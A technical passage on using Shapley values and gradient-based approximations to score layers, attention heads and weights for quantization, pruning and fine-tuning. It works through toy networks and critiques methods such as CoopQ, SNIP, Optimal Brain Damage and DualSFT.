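Another way to avoid ruined networks is to degrade layers instead of deleting them. *IMPQ* (Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting layers of Llama 3.1-8B in random order made perplexity rise sharply after about five deletions. The paper's method, later renamed CoopQ, lowers a layer's precision from 4 bits per weight to 2. It then uses permutation sampling with 100 orders to estimate each layer's Shapley value, which is the average rise in loss per token when that layer's precision is lowered.

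The purpose is to decide which layers should keep 4 bits when there isn't enough memory for all of them. CoopQ makes this decision with a predictor that includes pairs of layers. Let q(i) be 1 if layer i has 2 bits and 0 if it has 4. The predicted rise in loss is

the sum of a(i) × q(i) over all layers, plus the sum of K(i, j) × q(i) × q(j) over all i and j.

The interaction term K(i, j) comes from the covariance of the rises recorded for layers i and j across the random orders. To reduce noise, Zhao and colleagues halve the covariances between different layers but keep each layer's own variance in full. To avoid counting interactions twice, they set a(i) to layer i's Shapley value minus its interaction terms with all other layers. An integer-programming solver then finds the assignment with the lowest predicted loss among those that fit in memory.

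The covariances are meant to replace second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation, but they are a doubtful measure of interaction. In the product example, every order gives one weight a drop of 6 and the other a drop of 0, so their covariance is −9. In the saturating example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) with weights 2 and 6, the drops are 1 and 0, so the covariance is −1/4. Both covariances are negative, but the interaction terms should have opposite signs, because removing both weights causes a smaller drop than the separate removals combined in the product example (6 instead of 12) and a larger one in the saturating example (1 instead of 0). Covariances also have squared units, so measuring the loss in different units would change their size relative to a(i) and possibly the chosen assignment.

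The interaction terms made little difference when Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3.2-3B over a range of memory limits. Average perplexity was 2,790 with the halved covariances, 2,810 with no covariances and 2,830 with the full ones. Most of the method's advantage must therefore come from the individual layers' scores.

That advantage was large when memory was tight. With Gemma-2-9B at an average of 2 to 2.5 bits, CoopQ had a perplexity of 48.5 on WikiText-2, while the best of four methods that score layers in isolation had 189.6. With Llama 3.1-8B at 2.5 to 3 bits, the figures were 53.0 and 133.1. At 3.5 to 4 bits, a gradient-based score did better on Gemma-2-9B, with a perplexity of 16.8 against CoopQ's 22.0. Zhao and colleagues found little improvement from using more than 50 orders. Estimation took about 18 hours for Llama 3.1-8B on one GPU.

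*All for 1-Bit* (2026) uses sampled orders in a similar way to divide capacity among layers when compressing a language model to one bit per weight. It calls the scores interaction-aware because it tests each layer with a different set of other layers compressed in each order. The individual measurements do reflect interactions, but averaging them leaves one number per layer, so a planner can't use the scores to identify which two layers should not both lose capacity.

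### Keeping only pairs

One can also limit the interactions from the start. In the sum of building blocks behind the uniqueness theorem, the weight of a set T is called its Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of T's payoff that no smaller group accounts for. With v(∅) = 0, it is v({i}) for a single player and v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) for a pair. A player's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of all the sets it belongs to, each divided by the size of the set. Pairwise truncation drops all sets of three or more:

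φ(i) ≈ v({i}) + ½ × the sum, over all other players j, of the dividend of {i, j}.

For 12 players, this takes 78 payoffs instead of 4,096. It is exact for the product and saturating examples, which have no larger sets. For f = w1·w2·w3, however, it gives every weight a value of zero instead of 1/3. Redundancy makes the error larger. If any one of 12 players is enough for the full payoff of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/12, but truncation gives 1 − 11/2 = −4.5. A more basic problem when the payoff is accuracy is that a network reduced to one or two of its parts usually performs at chance.

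Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, avoids that problem by not measuring performance. The players are a layer's attention heads. For each of 500 school mathematics problems, he records which positions in the text each head attends to most. The payoff of a group of heads is the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how much they vary from problem to problem. A head whose attention varies a lot can therefore have a high value whether or not that variation helps the model predict.

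The formula for pairs also has a sign error. The dividend of a pair of heads is their joint entropy minus the sum of their separate entropies. This is never positive, because information the heads share is counted once in the joint entropy but twice in the sum. Bouchaffra uses the same quantity with the opposite sign, so his scores rise when heads duplicate one another, while the truncated Shapley value would fall.

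The small sample also limits the estimates. With 500 problems, no entropy can exceed ln 500, about 6.215. If a head's record is different for every problem, its entropy reaches this ceiling, and so does the entropy of any group containing it. Two heads at the ceiling then appear to share 6.215 units of information, even if they are unrelated. Bouchaffra reports this figure for nearly all pairs in the first layer of the language model BERT and interprets it as redundancy. With his sign convention, three such heads would have a dividend of −6.215, so the negative values he finds for every triple may also result from the small sample.

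He tested the scores by removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the heads in each layer of GPT-2. Perplexity rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 when he removed heads at random. When he removed less than about an eighth of the heads, removing them at random was sometimes better. He didn't compare the truncated scores with exact ones, although a GPT-2 layer has only 12 heads and he could have computed the entropies of all 4,096 subsets from the existing records.

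## Multiplying a weight by its gradient

Sampling and fitted predictors both require running the network with thousands of coalitions. A much faster estimate uses only the complete network. One forward pass computes the payoff, and one backward pass computes its derivative with respect to every weight. Multiplying each weight by its derivative estimates how much the payoff would fall without that weight.

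### From a removal to a derivative

Suppose we set one weight w to zero and leave all the others unchanged. Taylor's theorem, which approximates a smooth function from its value and derivatives at one point, gives the new payoff as

v(0) = v(w) − w × ∂v/∂w + ½ × w² × v″(ξ),

where v″(ξ) is the second derivative at some point ξ between 0 and w. The leave-one-out effect is therefore

v(w) − v(0) = w × ∂v/∂w − ½ × w² × v″(ξ).

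The weight-gradient product is the first term on the right. It is exact when the payoff is linear in w, which is true for every weight in the product example, f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1. Otherwise the error depends on how much the payoff curves between w and zero.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derive the same formula for the output of a whole filter. They drop the last term mainly because it takes too much computation, and partly because they expect ReLU units to keep it small. The second reason is weak, because removing a weight can switch a ReLU unit on or off, which the derivative does not capture.

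The payoff also has to be smooth. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Gradient scores therefore use an output or the loss as the payoff. If the payoff is the negative loss, −L, the product is −w × ∂L/∂w.

A second derivation starts from a mask. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) multiplies each weight w by a factor c, so the weight is present at c = 1 and absent at c = 0. Measuring how the loss changes when each weight is removed would take one forward pass per weight, usually millions in all, so *SNIP* lets c vary continuously and takes the derivative of the loss at c = 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the weight multiplied by its gradient, an identity that *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out. In the product example, the output with a mask on w1 is c·2·3 + 1, and its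 derivative with respect to c is 6, which equals the weight times its gradient, 2 × 3.

The mask version also works when a player is a group of weights, such as a filter. A single mask on a filter multiplies all of the filter's weights, so its derivative is the sum of their weight-gradient products. A group's Shapley value, in contrast, does not always equal the sum of its members' Shapley values. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, call such masks gates and use them to score filters.

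A tangent contains no interactions, so it predicts that a coalition's payoff equals the full payoff minus the sum of the missing players' weight-times-gradient products. These products are the exact Shapley values of the predicted payoff, just as the coefficients of an additive regression are the exact Shapley values of its predictions. In the product example, the tangent predicts a payoff of 7 − (6 + 6 + 1) = −6 for the empty network, but the real payoff is 0.

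### Two sources of error

The weight-gradient product differs from the Shapley value because it replaces a finite change with a tangent, and because it considers only the coalition that contains every other player. The leave-one-out effect uses the same single coalition but measures the finite change. Comparing all three numbers therefore separates the two errors:

| Network | Weights | Weight-gradient products | Leave-one-out effects | Shapley values |
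|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1·w2 + w3 | 2, 3, 1 | 6, 6, 1 | 6, 6, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) | 2, 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − w) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(w1 + w2) | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 1, −2 | 2, −1 |

In the product and saturating examples (the first two rows), weight times gradient equals the leave-one-out effect, so the tangent adds no error. The whole error comes from looking at a single coalition.

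The third network has only one weight, so there are no other players to average over, and the whole error comes from the tangent. The output is flat at 1 around w = 2, but it falls to 0 as w goes from 1 to 0. In the last network, w1 has both errors. Its tangent predicts a drop of 3, but ReLU stops the fall at zero, so the actual drop is only 1. That is less than the Shapley value of 2.

A better approximation of the finite change could at best make the products match the leave-one-out effects, which would be no improvement for the first two networks. In the special case of deep linear networks, dividing each product by the number of layers removes the coalition error exactly.

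### Scaling a unit's weights up and down

The product has an advantage over the size of a weight or its gradient alone because it doesn't change when a ReLU unit is rescaled. Since ReLU(a × z) = a × ReLU(z) for any positive a, multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling does change the sizes and gradients of those weights, so a score based on either alone depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

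If f = u × ReLU(w), with w = 2 and u = 3, the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for w and 2 for u, so each weight times its gradient is 6. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing u by 10 gives w = 20 with gradient 0.3, and u = 0.3 with gradient 20. This reverses the rankings by weight size and by gradient, but both products are still 6.

In general, the incoming weight is multiplied by a and its gradient is divided by a, so their product stays the same. This is easy to see in the mask version, because a mask of 1 is still 1 after its weight is rescaled. Lee and colleagues emphasise that their derivative measures the effect of a multiplicative change in the weight, whereas the ordinary gradient measures the effect of an additive one. They also note that normalisation layers affect the scale of the weights, which makes a weight's size an unreliable guide to its importance.

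Rescaling also leaves Shapley values unchanged if removing a weight means setting it to zero, because each coalition has the same payoff before and after. In the example, both weights have a Shapley value of 3. The argument does not cover units with smooth activation functions, most of which lack this property of ReLU.

### From gates to adapters

Molchanov and colleagues trace the use of gates to Mozer, who proposed in 1988 placing a gate after each layer, setting it to 1 and estimating importance from its negative gradient. Optimal Brain Damage, the best-known pruning method of the following years, used second derivatives and ignored first derivatives. The 2016 paper returned to the first-order score for image classifiers. Its method removes the filter with the lowest score, trains the network a little more and recalculates the scores to account for earlier removals.

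SNIP applies the score before training. It calculates the derivatives on a single batch of about 100 examples, keeps the connections whose derivatives have the largest absolute values, and then trains what remains. An untrained network performs at chance, so there is hardly any performance to divide among its weights. Lee and colleagues instead look for connections that strongly affect the loss in either direction, because training could make use of them. The scores are therefore a poor measure of what each weight contributes to the finished network.

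Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, put masks on the attention heads of a translation model and of the language model BERT. They removed 10% of the heads at a time, in order of their gradient scores, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% with no noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply when more were removed.

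This order worked better than one based on the measured effect of removing each head, which the gradient is meant to approximate. The measured effects may have been too small to rank. In one part of the translation model, only 8 of 96 heads changed the translation score significantly when removed alone, and half of those changes were improvements. The gradient scores also came from the loss, which can reflect changes too small to alter a translation. The result supports using the score to order heads for removal, but it isn't evidence that the tangent is accurate.

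The same experiments show the limits of relying on a single coalition. Most heads could be removed individually with little loss. But when Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer, the translation score fell by 13.6 points from 36.

Researchers still used the product in 2025 and 2026, though often as part of a larger method. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) scores heads the same way Michel and colleagues did. It shows that masking several heads raises the loss by at most the sum of their scores plus a quadratic term. The paper then adds a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, because two heads that attend to text in very different ways can have similar gradient scores.

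*ShapLoRA* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaLoRA, which uses the absolute weight-gradient product to decide which components of a low-rank adapter to keep. The paper repeats an earlier criticism that this score assumes no other parameter changes, so it covers only one state of the model. This is the coalition error, which a better tangent approximation would not fix.

### Why the average gradient vanishes

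Most of these methods use absolute values or squares because the signed product is a poor measure of a weight's importance in a trained network. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, and at a minimum the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight is zero. Every weight-gradient product is then zero too, however badly the network would perform without the weight. Training usually stops a little short of the minimum, but the small derivatives that remain depend heavily on when it stopped.

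Suppose training penalises large weights by minimising L plus (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights. At the minimum, ∂L/∂w = −λw, so the weight-gradient product for the negative loss is λw². Ranking weights by this product is then the same as ranking them by size, which needs no gradient.

At the minimum, the derivatives for individual examples can be nonzero but cancel out, because some examples would have a lower loss if the weight were larger and others if it were smaller. Molchanov and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the product of weight and derivative for each example before averaging. If these products follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. This average is proportional to the standard deviation, not to the variance as the paper says.

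The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls the use of first derivatives "odd", given the convincing case for ignoring them after training, and then reports this argument in reply. Michel and colleagues also found that taking the absolute value was crucial, because large positive and negative contributions from different examples would otherwise cancel.

Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation, but the result is no longer an estimate of what happens when the weight is removed. Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts w for every input, and let the loss be the squared error. Each row of the table describes a dataset of two examples for which w = 2 is the best weight:

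| Correct answers | Loss with w = 2 | Loss with w = 0 | Effect of removal | Average product | Average absolute product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Removing the weight raises the loss by 4 in every case, and because the weight is the only player, 4 is also its Shapley value. The average absolute product ranges from 0 to 8 because it measures how much the two examples' gradients for the weight differ. When a model fits its data perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the score is zero.

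The score can still rank the parts of one network reasonably well. For a network with one output, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to a weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the weight's effect on the output. The first factor is the same for every weight, so on a given example, weights' scores differ because of their effects on the output. But the first factor is close to zero on examples that the network gets right with confidence, so the average score mostly reflects examples that the network gets wrong or is unsure about.

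### Squares, batches and groups

Molchanov and colleagues used squares instead of absolute values in 2019. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answers, the average square of a gate's derivative over individual examples estimates an entry of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to each parameter.

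In practice, the gradient is averaged over a small batch of examples before it is squared, and the squares are then averaged over many batches. Averaging within a batch brings back part of the cancellation. If the products for single examples have mean zero and variance σ², the expected square of their average over B examples is σ²/B. With batches of 256 examples, the expected scores are therefore 256 times smaller than with single examples. This doesn't change the expected ranking as long as the means are exactly zero. If they aren't, larger batches give more weight to any average gradient that remains after training.

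To score a filter, one can multiply each weight by its gradient, add up the products and square the total, or square each product and add up the squares. The squared total is a first-order estimate of the squared change in loss when all the weights are removed together. But Molchanov and colleagues found that for large groups it had a very low correlation with the measured effect of removal, again because average gradients tend to zero at the end of training. They therefore add up the squares when they score filters without gates. If two weights have products of 5 and −5, the squared total is 0 and the sum of squares is 50, so the sum of squares does not account for the weights offsetting each other.

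### What the absolute value destroys

The most obvious information lost is the **sign** of a part's effect. A part that lowers the loss gets the same score as one that raises it by the same amount, so removing the lowest-scoring parts may leave the harmful one in place. Ancona and colleagues improved untrained networks just by removing units with negative Shapley values, and they argue that ideal pruning scores should have a sign.

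Ancona and colleagues also explain why people get better results in practice when they ignore the sign of a unit's score. A unit may help a lot on some examples and hurt a lot on others. Its average score would then be near zero, marking it for removal even though part of the data depends on it. Vanishing gradients don't cause this problem, and it affects Shapley values too. Ancona and colleagues therefore rank units by their average Shapley value plus twice its standard deviation across examples. These scores no longer divide the payoff among the units, but a unit that hurts on nearly all examples still ranks near the bottom.

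**Efficiency** fails in the product and saturating examples even with signed products. For ReLU(w1 + w2) with weights 3 and −2, the signed products happen to sum to the payoff of 1, but their absolute values sum to 5 and their squares sum to 13. Squares are also in squared units of payoff, so there is no reason to expect them to sum to a payoff.

Taking absolute values also breaks **linearity**, though less obviously. Averages of absolute values still combine correctly across datasets, such as those of hospitals that cannot share patient data, but only if every hospital takes the absolute value once per patient. In the second row of the table above, the two examples have products of 4 and −4. Their average score is 4 if we score them separately, but the score is 0 if we treat the pair as a single payoff.

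The definition of the score must therefore specify the unit over which one takes the absolute value. For a filter, the 2016 score averages the products over all positions in an image before taking the absolute value, so products can cancel within an image but not across images. With a language model, the ranking may depend on whether one takes absolute values per word, per sentence or per batch. Signed products and Shapley values for the average loss don't require this choice.

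### A network that picks the larger number

Ancona and colleagues constructed a small network in which gradient scores fail completely. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and it outputs the larger of the two. It does this with three ReLU units, and a fourth has no influence on the output:

- A contributes ½ × ReLU(x2 − x1),
- B contributes ½ × ReLU(x1 − x2),
- C contributes ½ × ReLU(x1 + x2),
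- D has an outgoing weight of zero.

A and B together contribute half the difference between the inputs, and C contributes half the inputs' sum. These contributions add up to the larger input. The players are the four units, and the payoff is the negative mean squared error.

Ancona and colleagues set four requirements for a good scoring method. It should show that D is useless, give A and B equal scores, give A, B and C nonzero scores, and rank A and B below C, because A and B are each active for only half of the inputs.

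The network's output is exactly right for every input. The derivative of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it is zero for every input and every unit. All four units therefore have a gradient score of zero, whether the score is the gradient alone or the product. Taking absolute values or squares doesn't change this, because the gradient is zero on each input rather than cancelling across inputs.

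The Shapley values can be worked out by hand. Let a, b, c and d be the units' contributions to the output for a given input, and m their sum, the larger input. If some units are missing, the error is the sum of their contributions, and the loss is the average of its square. Multiplying out this square gives one term for each missing unit, such as a², and one for each pair, such as 2ac. A pair's term appears only when both units are missing, so each unit gets half of it. The value of A is therefore the average of

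a² + ab + ac + ad = a × (a + b + c + d) = a × m.

So each unit's Shapley value is the average product of its contribution and the correct output. For A, the product is ½ × (x2 − x1) × x2 when x2 is larger and 0 otherwise, which averages 6.25. B has the same value by symmetry. For C, the product is ½ × (x1 + x2) × m. The average of m² is 50 and that of x1·x2 is 25, so C's value is ½ × (50 + 25) = 37.5.

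| Unit | Gradient scores | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| B | 0 | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| C | 0 | 29.17 | 37.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **33.33** | **50** |

The Shapley values meet all four requirements and sum to 50, the loss that Ancona and colleagues give for the network with all units removed. The leave-one-out effects also meet the requirements, but their sum is too small. The tangent therefore makes the gradient scores useless here, while using a single coalition only distorts the sizes.

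If the payoff is the average output instead of the loss, the products for the four units are 0.83, 0.83, 5 and 0. These are the exact Shapley values, because the output is a plain sum of the units' contributions. They add up to 6.67, the average of the larger input. But with this payoff, a unit gets credit for raising the output whether or not a higher output is correct, so it can replace the loss only in cases like this one, where the output is known to be right.

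A loss of exactly zero is unusual, but large networks can come close to it on their training data. Calculating the scores on new examples helps because the network makes more mistakes on them.

### Gradient attributions in parameter decomposition

Researchers who study how networks work have recently stopped using the gradient in one area. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights, so that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. A component can include small parts of many weights across several layers, and the hope is that each one carries out one recognisable step of the computation.

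The method requires identifying which components matter for each input. Testing this exactly would take a forward pass for every combination of removed components, so Braun and colleagues estimate it from the gradients of the outputs, which takes one forward pass plus one backward pass per output. The method then adds up the k components with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the original output. An error in the scores does more harm here than in pruning, because it also affects which components are trained to reproduce that output.

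The method found the right components in three kinds of small test network, but it needed extensive tuning. Braun and colleagues suspected that the gradients were one reason. They note that gradient-based estimates usually work reasonably well but become unreliable when gradients are small, for example because of a saturated softmax. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is saturated when one probability is close to 1. Small changes in the scores then hardly affect that probability, even if removing a component would change it completely. The estimate fails in the same way for the one-weight network 1 − ReLU(1 − w).

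In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the method and gave three reasons: each component took as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on the choice of k, and gradient attributions are often poor approximations of the true effect of removing a component.

The new method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and tests them by random ablation. For every input, a small trained function gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and trains the weakened network to produce the original output. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a piece should keep a high importance only if weakening it, alone or with others, changes the output. Every combination of removals has some chance of being tested.

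The method found the right components in all the earlier test networks and in two harder ones where its predecessor had failed. Bushnaq and colleagues no longer use gradients to measure importance, though they still use them to train the importance function. They also changed the form of the components and dropped the fixed k, so the better results aren't clean evidence against measuring importance with gradients.

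Random ablation can detect redundancy that gradients miss. With masks m1 and m2 on its weights, the saturating example outputs 1 as long as 2·m1 + 6·m2 is at least 1. Both weight-gradient products are zero, but removing both weights on that basis would destroy the output. Assigning both weights an importance of zero would also fail under random ablation, because the random masks would sometimes both be close to zero and the output would drop below 1.

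However, the importances are not Shapley values. If we treat the two weights as the pieces, the assignment with the smallest total importance that always preserves the output gives 1/6 to w2 and 0 to w1, since a sixth of w2's value of 6 is enough on its own. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each weight. The method looks for a small sufficient set of pieces, so it doesn't divide credit between substitutes.

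*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this approach to language models and still defines importance by full and partial ablations. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay fully in place, while one with an importance of 0 may be weakened by any amount. Predicting these importances takes a separate eight-layer transformer.

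## Correcting the product with curvature or a path

The weight-gradient product uses the slope of the payoff only at the complete network. One correction uses second derivatives at that point to account for how the slope changes as the weights shrink. The other averages the slope over versions of the network with all the weights scaled down together. Each correction gives exact Shapley values for some payoffs and needs far fewer evaluations than sampling.

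### Splitting each interaction in half

Write g_i for the derivative of the payoff with respect to weight w_i, and H_ij for the rate at which g_i changes when w_j moves. The table of all the H_ij is the Hessian matrix H. By a second-order Taylor expansion, setting all the weights in a set R to zero lowers the payoff by approximately

the sum of w_i·g_i over all i in R, minus ½ × the sum of w_i·H_ij·w_j over all i and j in R.

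If we treat this estimate as a game in its own right, we can work out its exact Shapley values. Suppose we remove the weights in a random order, and P is the set of weights removed before w_i. Removing w_i then lowers the payoff by

w_i·g_i − ½·w_i²·H_ii − the sum of w_i·H_ij·w_j over all j in P.

Every other weight belongs to P in half of the orders, so the average contains half of each term in the last sum:

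φ(i) = w_i·g_i − ½·w_i·(Hw)_i,

where (Hw)_i is the sum of H_ij·w_j over all weights, including w_i itself. Each pair of weights shares its interaction equally. The values sum to the estimated payoff of the full network minus that of the empty one, which may differ from the real amount.

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10^18 entries, but the formula uses only the product Hw. We can compute this product by multiplying each derivative by a fixed copy of its weight, adding the results and differentiating the sum. This takes roughly as much computation as another gradient calculation.

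In the product example, f = w1·w2 + w3 with weights 2, 3 and 1, the only nonzero second derivative is the mixed one for w1 and w2, which equals 1, so (Hw)_1 = 3 and (Hw)_2 = 2. The corrected value of w1 is 6 − ½·2·3 = 3, that of w2 is 6 − ½·3·2 = 3, and the value of w3 stays at 1. All three match the exact Shapley values because this payoff has no terms beyond the second order.

The formula also works for the network that outputs the larger of two numbers, where every gradient score was zero. With a mask on each of the four units, the squared error is a quadratic function of the masks. The second derivative of the payoff with respect to any two masks is −2 times the average product of the two units' contributions, so the formula gives each unit the average product of its contribution and the correct output. These averages are 6.25, 6.25, 37.5 and 0, which are the exact Shapley values.

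### What the diagonal leaves out

In a fully trained network, the derivatives of the average loss are zero and only the curvature term remains. The Shapley value is then ½·w_i·(Hw)_i, where H is the Hessian of the loss. Optimal Brain Damage, which Le Cun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1990, keeps only the diagonal entries of the Hessian. Its score, ½·H_ii·w_i², contains no other weight and equals the leave-one-out effect in the quadratic game.

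A model that predicts w1 + w2, with both weights equal to 1 and a correct answer of 2, shows how the full formula differs from Optimal Brain Damage. The squared error is 0 with both weights, 1 with either one and 4 with neither. Whichever weight is removed first raises the loss by 1, and the other raises it by 3, so each weight's Shapley value is the average, 2. All the second derivatives are 2, so the full formula also gives ½·1·(2 + 2) = 2 for each weight. Optimal Brain Damage gives only half of that, 1, because it leaves out the interaction between the two weights.

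*Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, argues against the diagonal assumption and also addresses how to adjust the remaining weights after a deletion. In this model, one could delete w2 and raise w1 to 2 without increasing the loss. Deleting one weight therefore raises the loss by 1 if the other stays as it is and by 0 if it can adjust, while the Shapley value is 2. The figure that allows adjustment is more useful to someone who plans to retrain after pruning.

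If the payoff is the output of a ReLU network, the diagonal entries of the Hessian usually add nothing. Each weight appears at most once on any path through an ordinary feed-forward network, so the output is piecewise linear in that weight, and its second derivative with respect to the weight is zero almost everywhere. In the product example, the diagonal correction leaves the products at 6, 6 and 1.

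Even the full Hessian describes the function only near the complete network. The saturating example, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − w1 − w2) with weights 2 and 6, is flat there, so its second derivatives are also zero and the formula still gives each weight 0 instead of 1/2. The formula also fails for f = w1·w2·w3 with all weights equal to 1. Each derivative is 1 and each (Hw)_i is 2, so each weight gets 1 − ½·2 = 0 instead of 1/3.

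### Crediting a training step

Setting a weight to zero is often too large a change for a Taylor expansion to approximate well, but a single training step changes the weights much less. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses Taylor expansions of single steps to divide credit among training examples. The players are the examples in a batch, a coalition is the set of examples used for the step, and the payoff is the resulting fall in loss on a validation example. Without curvature, an example's value is the learning rate times the dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient. The second-order formula adds the interaction terms, split in half as above, so near-duplicate examples share credit. Because Shapley values are linear, an example's values for each step add up to its value for the whole run.

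In tests on the language model GPT-2, Wang and colleagues measured relative errors in the payoff of less than 10% with the first-order calculation and less than 4% with the second-order one, which includes curvature. The first-order calculation hardly slowed training, while the second-order one roughly doubled training time.

*One Algorithm, Two Goals* (Chen, Yang and Wu, 2026) extends this approach, known as In-Run Data Shapley, to parameters. Its method, DualSFT, selects a small share of a language model's weights and training examples for fine-tuning. When it scores weights, a coalition is the set of weights that may change in one gradient step from a common checkpoint. A weight removed from the coalition keeps its checkpoint value. The payoff is the reduction in validation loss.

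Let G_i be the sum of the training gradients for weight i, q_i the gradient of the validation loss, and η the step size. A weight in the coalition moves by −η·G_i. With H as the Hessian of the validation loss at the checkpoint, the Shapley value in the second-order game is

φ(i) = η·q_i·G_i − ½·η²·G_i·(HG)_i.

The weight-gradient product has become a product of two gradients, which is positive when the training step moves the weight in a direction that lowers the validation loss. Theorem 1 in the paper proves that this formula gives the exact Shapley values of the second-order game. It proves the same for two simpler games, one without the curvature term and one that keeps only the diagonal of H. The proof uses the earlier fact that any other player comes before i in half of the orders.

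The Shapley values are exact only for these substitute games. The first-order estimate of the payoff has an error of order η², and the estimate with the full Hessian has an error of order η³. Halving the step η reduces these errors by factors of about four and eight, respectively. Dropping the Hessian's off-diagonal terms brings back an error of order η².

DualSFT uses the diagonal version, which replaces the last term with ½·η²·c_i·G_i², where c_i is the curvature of weight i. In this game the weights do not interact, so each one's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect, and picking the highest-scoring weights is the best choice within the game. The scores for training examples still include interactions, because different examples can move the same weight.

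Chen and colleagues take the c_i from the training algorithm AdamW, which keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients. The c_i aren't second derivatives either, since the square root of that average is always positive and the curvature of a loss can be negative. They describe the square root as a practical substitute for the exact diagonal of the Hessian.

### DualSFT in practice

The whole procedure has four steps:

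1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random 5% of the data to get the checkpoint and the c_i.
2. Add up the training gradients over the remaining examples, and compute the validation gradient on 1,024 others. The validation loss includes a penalty for departing from the original model's confident predictions, measured on a further 2,048 examples.
3. Score all the weights and examples, and keep the 5% of weights and 10% of examples with the highest scores. The scores keep their signs, so a weight whose update would do harm ranks at the bottom.
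4. Return to the original model and fine-tune only the selected weights on the selected examples.

Chen and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The table shows results for a version of their method that selects weights but trains on all the data, a set of programming exercises. HumanEval measures programming ability. The next column averages four tests of other abilities, which fine-tuning tends to damage, and the last column averages those two scores. NanoAdam had the best overall score of four rival methods that also train only some of the weights.

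| Model | Method | HumanEval | Other abilities | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | All weights | 44.7 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| | NanoAdam | 43.5 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| | DualSFT | 44.5 | 49.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | All weights | 58.1 | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| | NanoAdam | 56.3 | 55.1 | 55.7 |
| | DualSFT | 57.5 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | All weights | 75.6 | 67.1 | 71.3 |
| | NanoAdam | 73.4 | 71.6 | 72.5 |
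| | DualSFT | 75.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 |

DualSFT leads NanoAdam by about one point overall on every model, a small but consistent difference given standard deviations of about half a point over three runs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the one-point lead there on Llama is fewer than two problems.

Selecting both weights and examples gave a larger advantage. The full method beat the best combination of separate selection methods by 2.5, 2.6 and 3.2 points overall on the three models. On mathematics problems, which the researchers tried with the two smaller models, it led by 1.6 and 2.2 points. But on programming, TALR, a method designed specifically to prevent forgetting, scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the best version of DualSFT.

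Another comparison tested whether ranking weights by the product of two gradients works better than ranking them by a squared gradient. With the same checkpoint, data and learning rate, Llama's overall score was 45.5 with squared training gradients, 46.5 with the first-order product, and 47.1 with the curvature term added to the product. A large squared training gradient means that a weight would move a lot, but not that the move would lower the validation loss.

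The researchers also checked the predictions directly. They drew 64 random sets of weights, fine-tuned each set for a fixed number of steps, and correlated the predicted ranking of the sets with the ranking by actual improvement in validation loss:

| Training steps | Curvature, after brief fine-tuning | First-order, after brief fine-tuning | First-order, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
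| 200 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The predictions get worse as training moves away from the checkpoint, as expected of a score based on one step. The size of the improvement from the curvature term is harder to explain. DualSFT sets η so that η·G_i equals the learning rate (0.00002 for Llama) times the average training gradient. The ratio of the correction to the first-order term is therefore 0.00001 × c_i × (average training gradient / validation gradient). In a model with three billion weights, c_i, the typical gradient of a single weight, should be far below 1. Unless the two gradients differ enormously in size, the correction changes a score by less than one part in 100,000, which is too little to reorder many weights. Either the code scales the terms differently from the published formula, or the gains have another cause.

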